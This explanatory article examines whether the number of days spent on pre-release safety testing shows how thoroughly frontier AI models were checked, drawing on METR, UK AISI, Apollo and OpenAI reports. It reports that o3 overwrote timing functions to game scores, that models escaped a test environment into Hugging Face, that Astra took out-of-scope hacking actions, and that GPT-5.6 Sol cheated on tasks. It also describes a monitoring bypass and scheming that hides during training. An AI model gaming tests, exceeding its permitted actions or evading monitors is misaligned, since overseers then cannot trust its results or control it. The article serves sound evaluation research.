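# Length of Testing as a Measure of How Thoroughly an AI Model Was Checked for Safety

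## How AI models are tested before release and the dispute over days and months

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before releasing them to the public. Most of this testing takes place between the end of training and release, and the length of that gap, in days or months, has become a popular measure of how carefully a company checked its model. Testing time is easier to state and compare than thoroughness. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards safety evaluations as the best tool available for judging how risky a model is, but warns that policymakers need to know what each kind of test measures before interpreting the results.

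### From the end of training to release

To make a model, developers adjust billions of numbers inside a computer program until it predicts text well, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Along the way they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and testers often start on one of these while the company is still working on the version it will release. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave outside organisations early checkpoints of GPT-5, along with some of its own test results to show them where the model's abilities had grown.

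Much of the testing consists of evaluations, which measure what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Many evaluations run automatically. A program gives the model a task, records what the model writes or does, and marks the result against an answer key or a checking script. Since a model can respond differently to the same task on different attempts, testers usually repeat the task and report a success rate. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well a model handles practical questions in virology. Testing can also show how a model tends to behave. When METR, a non-profit research institute that studies how far AI systems can work on their own, tested OpenAI's model o3, the model gamed the scoring in roughly 1–2% of test cases. In one case, the technology news site The Decoder reported, o3 overwrote Python's timing functions, so its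 run times came out far too short.

Evaluations of this kind catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. Red-teaming is more open-ended, with people or programs searching for ways a model or its safeguards can fail. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this for OpenAI with a team of biosecurity specialists and specialists in attacking AI systems. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It switched off some protections during the tests so that the team could probe parts of the system separately, and it let the team read the reasoning that its monitoring models write out as they work. OpenAI describes the collaboration as continuous and not tied to any one launch, so these weeks or months of expert attack are not part of any single model's testing period.

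A low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers phrased the task badly, gave the model too little room to work, or left out a tool it needed. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, settings or further training. Further training matters most for a model whose files anyone can download, because a malicious user can do the same training in private. Before OpenAI released such a model, gpt-oss-120b, its researchers played the malicious user to test whether further training could push the model past the danger thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the abilities that call for stronger protection. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, which went to the researchers and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that weighs such findings.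 The review was deliberately narrow, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval.

In that review METR acted as an external evaluator, a tester from outside the company that built the model. External evaluators also run their own tests. Apollo Research, a British organisation, tested OpenAI's model o1 for scheming, meaning covert action by a model against its developers, while METR tested it on tasks in autonomous work and AI research. In its report to the OECD, an intergovernmental body that collects AI companies' accounts of their safety practices, OpenAI said that such findings inform its own review of a model. OpenAI has also given testers in cybersecurity and biology two versions of a model, one with safeguards and one without. Testers need the version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and the version with them to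 find out how much of that an ordinary user could access.

Companies choose which outside groups test their models, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described safety testing as dependent on their voluntary cooperation with those groups. Timing has also caused friction. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested the final checkpoint shortly before its public release. Even with good access, a clean result from an external evaluator is limited evidence of safety. UK AISI regards independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses, and considers the science too young for anyone to certify that a system is safe.

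The company describes this work and its results in a system card, a report published with the model, though it can appear months later. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, but the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August. The accompanying scorecard had four grades: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model only if it scored medium or below with protections in place, and to continue developing a model only if it scored high or below.

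The last step, the release decision, leaves people to judge whether the evidence satisfies rules like this one. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The dispute was over whether the company's own framework had required extra safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the requirement applied only where high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy. It based this conclusion on "proxy evaluations", which test something that stands in for the ability in question, and on the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. So a model can complete what OpenAI called its "full testing and governance process" while outsiders still dispute whether the company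 interpreted the results correctly.

### The April 2025 report and OpenAI's reply

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of its newest models from months to days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes the eight as "familiar with the matter", and TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) identifies them as OpenAI staff or outside testers. They said that the people who assess the risks of OpenAI's models had recently had "just days" for their evaluations, that testing had become less thorough, and that the company was putting less time and fewer resources into reducing the dangers.

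Reports on o3's testing period compared it with that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months and o3, then unreleased, for days. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that testers had "up to" six months for GPT-4, which is a weaker claim, since some may have had much less. Its figure of under a week for o3 depends on speculation that OpenAI would release the model the following week. METR's evaluation of o3 before release lasted three weeks, so not every tester had only days.

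One person with knowledge of the o3 tests told the paper, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." This person said the company wanted the model out faster because demand had grown, and called the result "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a tester who also said this was the moment for more caution. Another source recalled that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into its testing. The sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI.

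Two of the complaints in the report had little to do with the length of testing, and short summaries tend to leave them out. The first concerned elicitation. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests of whether someone could adapt a model for uses such as making a biological weapon, which require custom datasets, further training and outside experts. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had run these tests only on older and less capable models. The Decoder points to the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model from early 2025, in which the only result of this kind was for GPT-4o. The second complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released a different version, which a former technical employee called bad practice. More testing time is neither necessary nor sufficient to address either complaint.

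Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had struck a "good balance of how fast we move" and how thorough it was, as quoted by TechBriefly. OpenAI mainly attributed its shorter testing periods to having automated some of its tests. It maintained that the checkpoints its testers saw were nearly identical to the final versions. On further training, it replied that no standard required the procedure, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. It also said it had tested its models, and reduced their risks, with catastrophic harm in mind.

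OpenAI did not deny in this reply that testing had become shorter. It offered automation as the reason a shorter period could be enough, so the company and its critics broadly agreed about the change but disagreed about its significance. Windows Central, The Decoder and City AM all relay the reply, but none says how many tests the company had automated, how many hours this saved, or whether testers had used that time for other work. Readers in April 2025 had little with which to check either the company's account or that of the eight unnamed people.

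A similar complaint had surfaced in July 2024, when the Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into a single week. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) contrasted the report with the promises on safe testing that the company had made to the White House. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people told the Post that the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risk to meet a May launch date that the leadership had set. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Invitations to the launch party went out before testing began.

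OpenAI's answer in 2024 differed from the one it gave a year later. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the preparedness team, which is responsible for catastrophic risks, said that the team had done all the tests, but that the compressed schedule was "just not the best way to do it" and the company was rethinking its approach. Nobody seems to have argued at that point that new tools had made a week sufficient. The week also did not cover the whole product. OpenAI held back GPT-4o's voice features until the autumn, saying that safety tests on them were still going on.

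The shortest version of the claim spread furthest in 2025. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) told readers of the news site Semafor in one sentence that testing time had fallen from months to days. Outsiders had few other facts about the testing. Britain and the United States had no binding rules on testing such models, and City AM quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that no law required the companies to tell the public what their models could do. An employee who cannot give a reporter the test results can still say how long the testers had.

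By the autumn of 2026, some outside testing had moved away from the last days before a launch. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work as assessors inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its part as six people for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use of the models. OpenAI still set the terms, and the safety researchers NPR's Huo Jingnan interviewed for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought they were far narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

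News stories about new models still report how long testing lasted, and a number of days is often the only measure of effort the public sees. If a new model was reportedly tested for N days, what can we conclude about how well it was checked?

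## What critics and companies infer from the number of days

When a company tests a new model for ten days, a critic and a company spokesperson will usually draw opposite conclusions from that number. Each relies on facts that the number does not include, such as how many people worked on the tests, what they tried, when they began and who heard the results. Because the two sides rely on different facts, they can argue at length without addressing each other's objections.

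### The critics' inference

Critics reason that testers with less time do less work and find fewer problems, which makes testing less likely to change the release.

The length of a testing period shows how much work was done only if the level of staffing is known. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares what outside testers can do in shorter and longer periods, and explicitly assumes constant staffing, so that longer access means more expert hours. In practice, staffing varies widely. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen gathered published testing periods with an AI model's help and spot-checked the results. One entry, from the system card for GPT-5, describes more than 70 experts at Microsoft attacking the model over several weeks. METR sent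 one member of staff to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for three weeks in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The two exercises look alike if only their durations are reported. To show that a shorter testing period meant less work, a critic needs head counts or hours for both the old period and the new one. The sources for the April 2025 report gave a little of this information, saying that resources had fallen along with time.

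More work should turn up more problems, though the return on extra weeks may fall quickly. In their paper on access, Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities, because they lack the time to design new tests, build software that brings out the model's abilities, or repeat tests that failed. This is a judgement based partly on testers' own reports, not a measurement. The critics' best-known case is a tester's statement that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities came to light only two months in. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a contrasting case from April 2026, in which UK AISI needed six hours of expert red-teaming to find a universal jailbreak (a general method for getting round the model's safeguards) in GPT-5.5. A dated log of discoveries would help to show whether testers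 make nearly all their serious finds in the first week or are still making them in the eighth, and so how much a shorter test would miss.

A finding can change a release only if someone with authority hears of it in time and is willing to move the date. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. Six days is long enough to postpone a launch, but probably too short to retrain a model and test it again. Extra weeks of testing won't change the release if the company refuses to move its date, and even a short test can stop a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A month earlier the company had paused parts of its work on Astra over cyber concerns. According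 to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model because of such concerns. The relevant evidence is a list of releases that testing delayed or altered, with the number of days between first results and launch in each case.

### The companies' inference

OpenAI has made most of the opposing argument, though usually one part at a time. The company says that it runs the same tests faster than before, that it starts them earlier, on checkpoints, and that each new model is a smaller change from the last. According to this argument, a shorter period doesn't make the testing less thorough.

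Automation does make tests faster. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in the same month as the Financial Times report, describes a growing suite of automated evaluations that can keep up with more frequent releases. People still have to check the output. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives a few days for running automated tests, but one to two weeks for the whole process, including quality checks and reporting. The institute also warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, because the automatic marking can be wrong and the tests may not bring out everything the model can do. To support the claim that it did the same work faster, a company would have to show that it ran the old list of tests on the new model, and how long each test took then and now.

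An earlier start helps testers judge the released model only if the version they see resembles it. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. Charnock and colleagues are less sure that this holds in general. They note that even in the 20 business days before a release, a model may change so much that the testers' version is too different from the final one. Some behaviour does change during training. The paper on embedded assessments cites research on o3, the model at the centre of the April 2025 dispute, in which the rate at which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. The change between a late checkpoint and the release may be far smaller, since that figure covers a whole stage. According to Charnock and colleagues, signs of scheming can also increase partway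 through training and then disappear from view, so someone who tests only the finished model could miss them. A company can support its claim that a checkpoint is nearly identical to the released model by running the same tests on both and publishing the scores.

The argument from smaller changes is the strongest. If testers examined the previous model thoroughly and the new one scores about the same, they can reasonably carry over the old conclusions. UK AISI aims to work this way, turning to slower methods when quick tests show a worrying rise over the best earlier models. OpenAI also points out that it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. But the argument holds only if an earlier model was thoroughly tested. According to a Financial Times article copied to a blog in Goldbach (2025), *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, OpenAI had never reported how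 o1 and o3-mini would score after further training on dangerous material. Comparing o3 with those two models therefore relies on a baseline for this risk that nobody outside the company has seen. Quick tests may also miss a worrying rise, and UK AISI lists how reliably they can stand in for slow ones among its open questions.

### Re-running known tests and searching for unknown problems

Even if OpenAI is right on all three points, its conclusion covers only tests that already exist. Critics and companies use "testing" for two activities. One is re-running known tests to compare a new model's scores with the last model's. The other is open-ended search, where skilled people look for problems that nobody has yet written a test for. For example, UK AISI's red-teamers sometimes start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and explore how far a model can get towards it.

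The institute sorts its work into tiers, and those with a larger share of human effort need more time. It published these timings before February 2025 and described them as an ideal it was still working towards.

| Tier | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days to run; one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand for the particular model, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
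| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people do a task | Several weeks |

Automation shortens open-ended search less because there is no answer key for a problem that nobody has thought of, and each discovery changes what the searcher should try next. METR found an example during its three weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool, so changing a single setting relabelled an AI agent's activity and let it avoid monitoring entirely. METR judged that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Most testing before release examines a model rather than a company's monitoring, but the method of search is much the same.

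AI agents can now do part of this searching too. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had so much material that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because earlier versions of their report had left questions open. OpenAI agreed to the extra visits, but a tester working towards a fixed release date might not get them. Charnock and colleagues warn that a hard deadline can discourage evaluators from following up unexpected findings. A deadline does less harm to a fixed list of tests, since the team can see which ones it has not finished.

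OpenAI's own framework makes the same division, pairing an automated suite with expert-led "deep dives" that the company plans to carry out less often, according to the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI credited automation for its shorter testing periods, which explains the time spent on the suite. The Financial Times' sources complained that nobody had further trained the newest models on dangerous material, which is part of the expert work. Both could have been entirely right, since they were describing different kinds of testing.

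### Four claims that people make with the same figure

Critics and companies often use the number of days to argue about how much work testers did, how much of that work outsiders did, whether there was time to act on the findings, and whether commercial pressure set the release date. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the Financial Times that companies could be "underestimating the worst risks" if they don't test further-trained models. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI spoke of "how thorough we are". Both were talking about the testing itself, and a list of tests and hours could settle their disagreement.

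Shakeel Hashim wrote of GPT-5.5 in Transformer, "All we have to rely on is OpenAI's word." OpenAI said that it had fixed the jailbreak UK AISI found, and that outside red-teamers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But UK AISI was unable to run proper tests of that version. Hashim does not attribute this to a shortage of days, and more days would not have helped if the institute lacked the right access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes the broader complaint that independent evaluation "relies on the goodwill" of a small group of companies. The length of outside testing also does not show how long a company tested in-house. The "days" in the Financial Times report covered testing by both staff and third parties, so readers could not tell how long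 each group had.

The length of testing also doesn't show whether a company had time to act on the results. The source who said that OpenAI "basically failed at the process" with GPT-4o and the team member who said that all the tests were done can both be right, because a team can finish every test but report the results after managers have sent invitations to the launch party. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, therefore asks companies to state how long they had to interpret results before release, which is a separate figure from the length of testing.

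The sharpest criticism tends to be about commercial pressure. "They are just not prioritising public safety at all," said a person who had tested GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo said of AI companies that "they're under lots of pressure to race each other". OpenAI's reply about automated tests doesn't address either remark, because a company can automate well and still choose its launch date in response to a rival's. Commercial pressure doesn't prove that testing was poor, since a date chosen for business reasons may leave ample time. Evidence about commercial pressure would have to come from inside the company and show when it chose the date, who chose it, and whether anyone responsible for safety could move it.

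### Why outsiders count days, and how they misread them

Outsiders count days partly because companies publish so little else. McCaslin and colleagues found that model reports frequently omit basic details of their methods. Information on durations is also incomplete. miclchen could list only models whose testing period was published or roughly known, and warns that the list may not represent the industry. A duration is also easy to check, because the release date is public and testers often record the day their access began. Checking a claim about staff hours would require the company's internal records. Testers themselves still describe the change in terms of time. In July 2026, some told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release.

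A very short testing period rules out some kinds of work. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, so it gave no formal assessment of the model. UK AISI had three working days with the same model, too few for a study of how much it helps human users, which can take several weeks. A long period makes such work possible but doesn't show that anyone did it. Even when one team has little time, another may have had longer, and a team that prepared its tests in advance can do a good deal in three days.

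Companies can fairly reply that readers easily misread the figure, and may underestimate or overestimate the testing. One week of tests was reported for GPT-4o, for example, but the model's system card describes outside red-teamers working on successive versions from early March to late June. Readers who know only about the week will miss about two and a half months of red-teaming before the launch on 13 May. The red-teaming dates alone may lead other readers to assume almost four months of checks before release, although about six weeks of that came after the launch.

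Published access periods can also make a company's testing look more thorough than it was. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to test Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and according to the system card, that week included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming".

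## Finding out what a stated duration covers

A number of days means little until the reader knows what somebody counted. Five questions settle most of that:

1. When did the clock start, and when did it stop?
2. Whose time is it, the company's or an outsider's?
3. Which checkpoint did the testers have, and how far did it differ from the released model?
4. Which risks did the testing cover?
5. Which results did the company carry over from an earlier model?

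The answers often sit in different documents, and the documents sometimes disagree.

### When the clock started and stopped

"Testing time" can refer to three periods. The access period runs from the day a tester first gets the model to the day the company releases it. The working period is the part of the access period when testers are running and analysing tests. The decision period runs from the first results to the release, while a finding could still change the company's plans.

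METR's evaluation of GPT-5 gives a figure for each. METR had its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. miclchen dates the release to 7 August, so the access period was 28 days. That is exactly 20 business days, the minimum described as appropriate for most tests in the EU's code of practice. METR's work took three weeks, according to both METR and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which fits the 22 days between the first checkpoint and the preliminary results. The decision period was the remaining six days. A reporter could truthfully write that METR had four weeks, three weeks or six days, and each would give readers a quite different impression.

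For some risks, even the six days came too late. METR had examined whether GPT-5 might greatly speed up AI research, sabotage its developers' work, or copy itself and keep running without human help. These dangers can arise as soon as a company uses a model internally or someone steals its files. METR therefore noted in the system card that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed when it received access. If the decision period ends when internal use begins, it was already over on 10 July.

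The stated start of testing can also be misleading. METR says its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from November 2025, took two weeks, and it published a dated log of that work. It received early checkpoints on 4 and 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was the final version. A day later, it was warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally run its tests again. Everything in METR's report dates from after the warning, except some results labelled as coming from an early checkpoint. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the report on 14 November and published it on the 19th. It therefore collected its main results in a week at most, and in about two days if they were already in the preliminary version.

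The earlier days were still useful. METR read through failed runs from an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks. Leaving them out raised its estimate of the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The change was too small to affect METR's conclusions, but a tester who first saw the model on 12 November would have had little time to look for the faulty tasks.

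A model can be released in stages. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model that day and other customers would get it "over the coming days". Results from a tester still working that week would have come too late for the first group but perhaps in time for the second. OpenAI's own staff had been using the model even earlier. For that internal use, the company had introduced an initial period of restricted use and alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend and could block it from wider use. Checking can also continue after release. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations because it had misconfigured the original runs.

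A stated duration can also be unclear about its units. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2024) puts METR's work at 15 days, whereas METR puts it at three weeks. The two figures match if OpenAI counted business days, but it doesn't specify whether it did. The card's date also needs checking, because its web page is dated 1 March 2024 but METR published its evaluation of the two models on 16 April 2025. Anyone counting back from the date on the page would be wrong by more than a year.

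### Whose time it was

A system card may give separate testing times for several groups. For GPT-5, OpenAI reports three weeks for METR, ten days for 19 contracted red-teamers with biology doctorates, one week for the research organisation FAR.AI and several weeks for Microsoft's team. Readers can't simply add these figures, because the groups may have worked at the same time. None of the figures gives the length of OpenAI's own testing.

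The groups also differ in how independent they are. OpenAI hired the biologists itself, and Microsoft, as miclchen points out, is OpenAI's largest investor. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies supply the access and computing credit it uses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement a company's internal processes but can't replace them. Company staff know the system and how they built it, while outsiders bring independence and specialist skills. Three months of in-house testing can't substitute for three days of outside testing if the question is whether anyone independent has checked a model.

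Outside testers may also spend part of their time waiting for information from the company. METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended partly on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions, such as whether anything in training had rewarded the model for hiding information. METR sent the list on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts on 10 November, four days before it shared its preliminary report. It did not independently verify the answers. METR could run other tests while it waited, but it had those answers for less than half of the period covered by its dated log.

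### Published testing periods

miclchen's compilation is the natural starting point for a comparison. The table below takes its figures from there and from the companies' and evaluators' own documents, and adds later releases. Some of the later entries have no length. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, METR lists the versions and information that OpenAI provided, but gives neither dates nor a length. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR's list of evaluations has a date, 22 September 2026, and no length.

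| Model and date | Outside tester | Published period | Kind of period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, starting a week before release | Access | METR; miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | Working | OpenAI; miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Access | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Working | OpenAI |
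| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 6 days | Decision | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Access | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Working | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days, from 13 November | Working | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, 2–9 April | Working | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No length in METR's report | – | METR |
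| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Working | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | "Limited", no figure | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | No length in METR's list | – | METR |

The seven days listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the eight listed for Claude Opus 4.5 cover different things. UK AISI had seven days in total with Sonnet 4.5 before its launch, including any time it needed to set up its tests and write up the results. The eight days for Opus 4.5 cover only testing, which ended about four days before Anthropic released the model on 24 November, leaving a short decision period.

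The rows in the table mix different testers, companies and kinds of period, so they can't reliably show a trend. The closest thing to a consistent series is METR's work on OpenAI's models, whose length rose from one week for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR gave no length for GPT-5.6 Sol. The shortest period in the table is the three days Apollo Research spent testing GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. The security company Irregular tested Astra's cyber abilities, and SecureBio tested its biological abilities. OpenAI describes the results of both in detail but doesn't say how long the tests took.

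### Which version the testers had

The terms in a system card give a rough idea of how close a tester's version was to the released one. METR had an "earlier checkpoint" of GPT-4.5 and "earlier checkpoints" of o3 and o4-mini. For Astra, OpenAI describes Apollo Research's version as "near-final" and "representative". Sometimes a card combines results from different versions. In one exercise, OpenAI gave red-teamers a series of o3 and o4-mini checkpoints while they compared several models' responses to requests that included images. It then grouped the checkpoints in the results, so a reader can't tell whether a finding applies to the version that customers received.

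METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a small direct comparison of an early checkpoint and the later one. METR gave both versions two software projects that it estimated would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The early checkpoint attempted each project three times and the later one twice, and all ten attempts failed. This is consistent with the two versions being alike, but it is weak evidence, because both could fail tasks this hard even if one were more capable. A convincing comparison needs tasks of middling difficulty, where a modest change in the model would affect the score.

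A company's safety training can also make the released version of a model look less able than it is. OpenAI tested Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological threats. It treats 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers, as a sign that a model may have reached OpenAI's High level of biological risk. Astra scored 63.33% but refused many questions. To get an upper limit, OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%. Testers who had only the version that refuses could have spent months on these questions without learning which figure was nearer the truth, so a stated duration should always come with a description of the testers' access.

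A model's name may also cover several models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 lists six variants, from a small "nano" model to a "pro" setting that runs more computation in parallel. METR spent its three weeks testing one of them, gpt-5-thinking.

### Which risks the testing covered

The more risks a team tests for in a given period, the less time each one gets. If a team has 20 days and tests for two risks, such as help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks, each gets ten days. If it tests for ten risks, each gets two days. The difference in actual testing time is larger, because each new area needs some preparation. If preparation takes a day and a half per area, the first plan leaves eight and a half days of testing for each risk and the second leaves half a day. That is a seventeenfold difference, although the stated duration is 20 days in both cases.

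This arithmetic assumes that one team works on one risk at a time. Ten teams working in parallel could each spend the full 20 days on their own risk, and one test can cover several risks, so the time spent on each risk may be longer than the division suggests. Even a rough division can still correct a misleading comparison. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 and examined three risks: a sharp speed-up of AI research, sabotage of the developer's work, and a model surviving on its own. It spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and set out to assess only the first and third, so both models got about seven days per risk. METR explained that it had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and that a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer. It did still consider whether the model might tamper with the evidence used to assess it. It also listed other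 risks it had left out, including misuse, persuasion, and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

Testers also split their time among model versions and test conditions. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in its eight days, and four configurations of Astra, with and without safeguards. UK AISI's work on Astra shows how much conditions can matter. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions left open whether the internet was off limits, Astra took out-of-scope actions, such as attacking simulated outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. A tester with time for only one set of instructions would have found a rate of either 12% or 0.4%.

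The scope of testing can also shrink when time runs short. UK AISI tested whether Astra could evade the systems that monitor its behaviour. It finished four tests in which the model answers questions, but could not complete those in which it acts as an agent over many steps, and it noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Someone who read only that UK AISI had tested Astra's "monitorability" would not know that the more realistic tests were not completed.

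### Which results came from an earlier model

Companies do not repeat every test for every release, and they sometimes disclose this in system cards. OpenAI reused the monitoring software from an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, to block dangerous biological content from GPT-5. It did no new tests of that software and reprinted the old results, in which the second of two monitoring stages caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set of examples. OpenAI gave no figure for how well the software caught such material in the new model's output. Several groups of red-teamers did test the combined system, either by attacking GPT-5 with monitoring in place or by submitting attacks that OpenAI then checked against it.

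OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations on the "pro" setting of GPT-5, because it regarded the results for gpt-5-thinking as "strong proxies". This is reasonable where the underlying model is the same, but less so for abilities that improve with extra computation.

Re-running an old test is different from reprinting an old result. For Astra, OpenAI re-ran attacks that red-teamers had found in earlier testing periods, to check that they no longer worked. The stated length of Astra's testing leaves out the work of finding those attacks months earlier, so it understates the effort behind the model. GPT-5's card has the opposite problem with its monitors. It includes results that nobody obtained during GPT-5's testing period, so the stated duration seems to cover more work than it did. A reader can mark each result in a card as new, repeated with an old test, or reprinted, and count only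 the first two as part of the stated duration.

### Risks that arise before the final checkpoint

Even good answers to all five questions assume that the model about to go on sale is the right thing to test. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) disputes this for scheming. It argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it never misbehaves badly where its developers would notice, and its reasoning is so hard to follow that they cannot work out how it would have acted in other circumstances. A half-trained model may fail to meet either condition, for instance by writing out its aims in its reasoning. If such signs disappear later in training, extra weeks testing the finished model would add very little.

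The case for extra checks depends on whether scheming is much easier to see during training than afterwards. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this, but it considers the scenario likely and argues that even a plausible chance would justify the checks. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a model of this kind emerge, so its argument rests on reasoning about how training works.

METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and more days of testing would not have settled which estimate to use. Yet METR found the open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that the company would notice worse behaviour too. METR was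 concerned about a later model that misbehaves less, because developers would have to find out whether it had improved or had learned to avoid being caught. According to METR, this is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", since it requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

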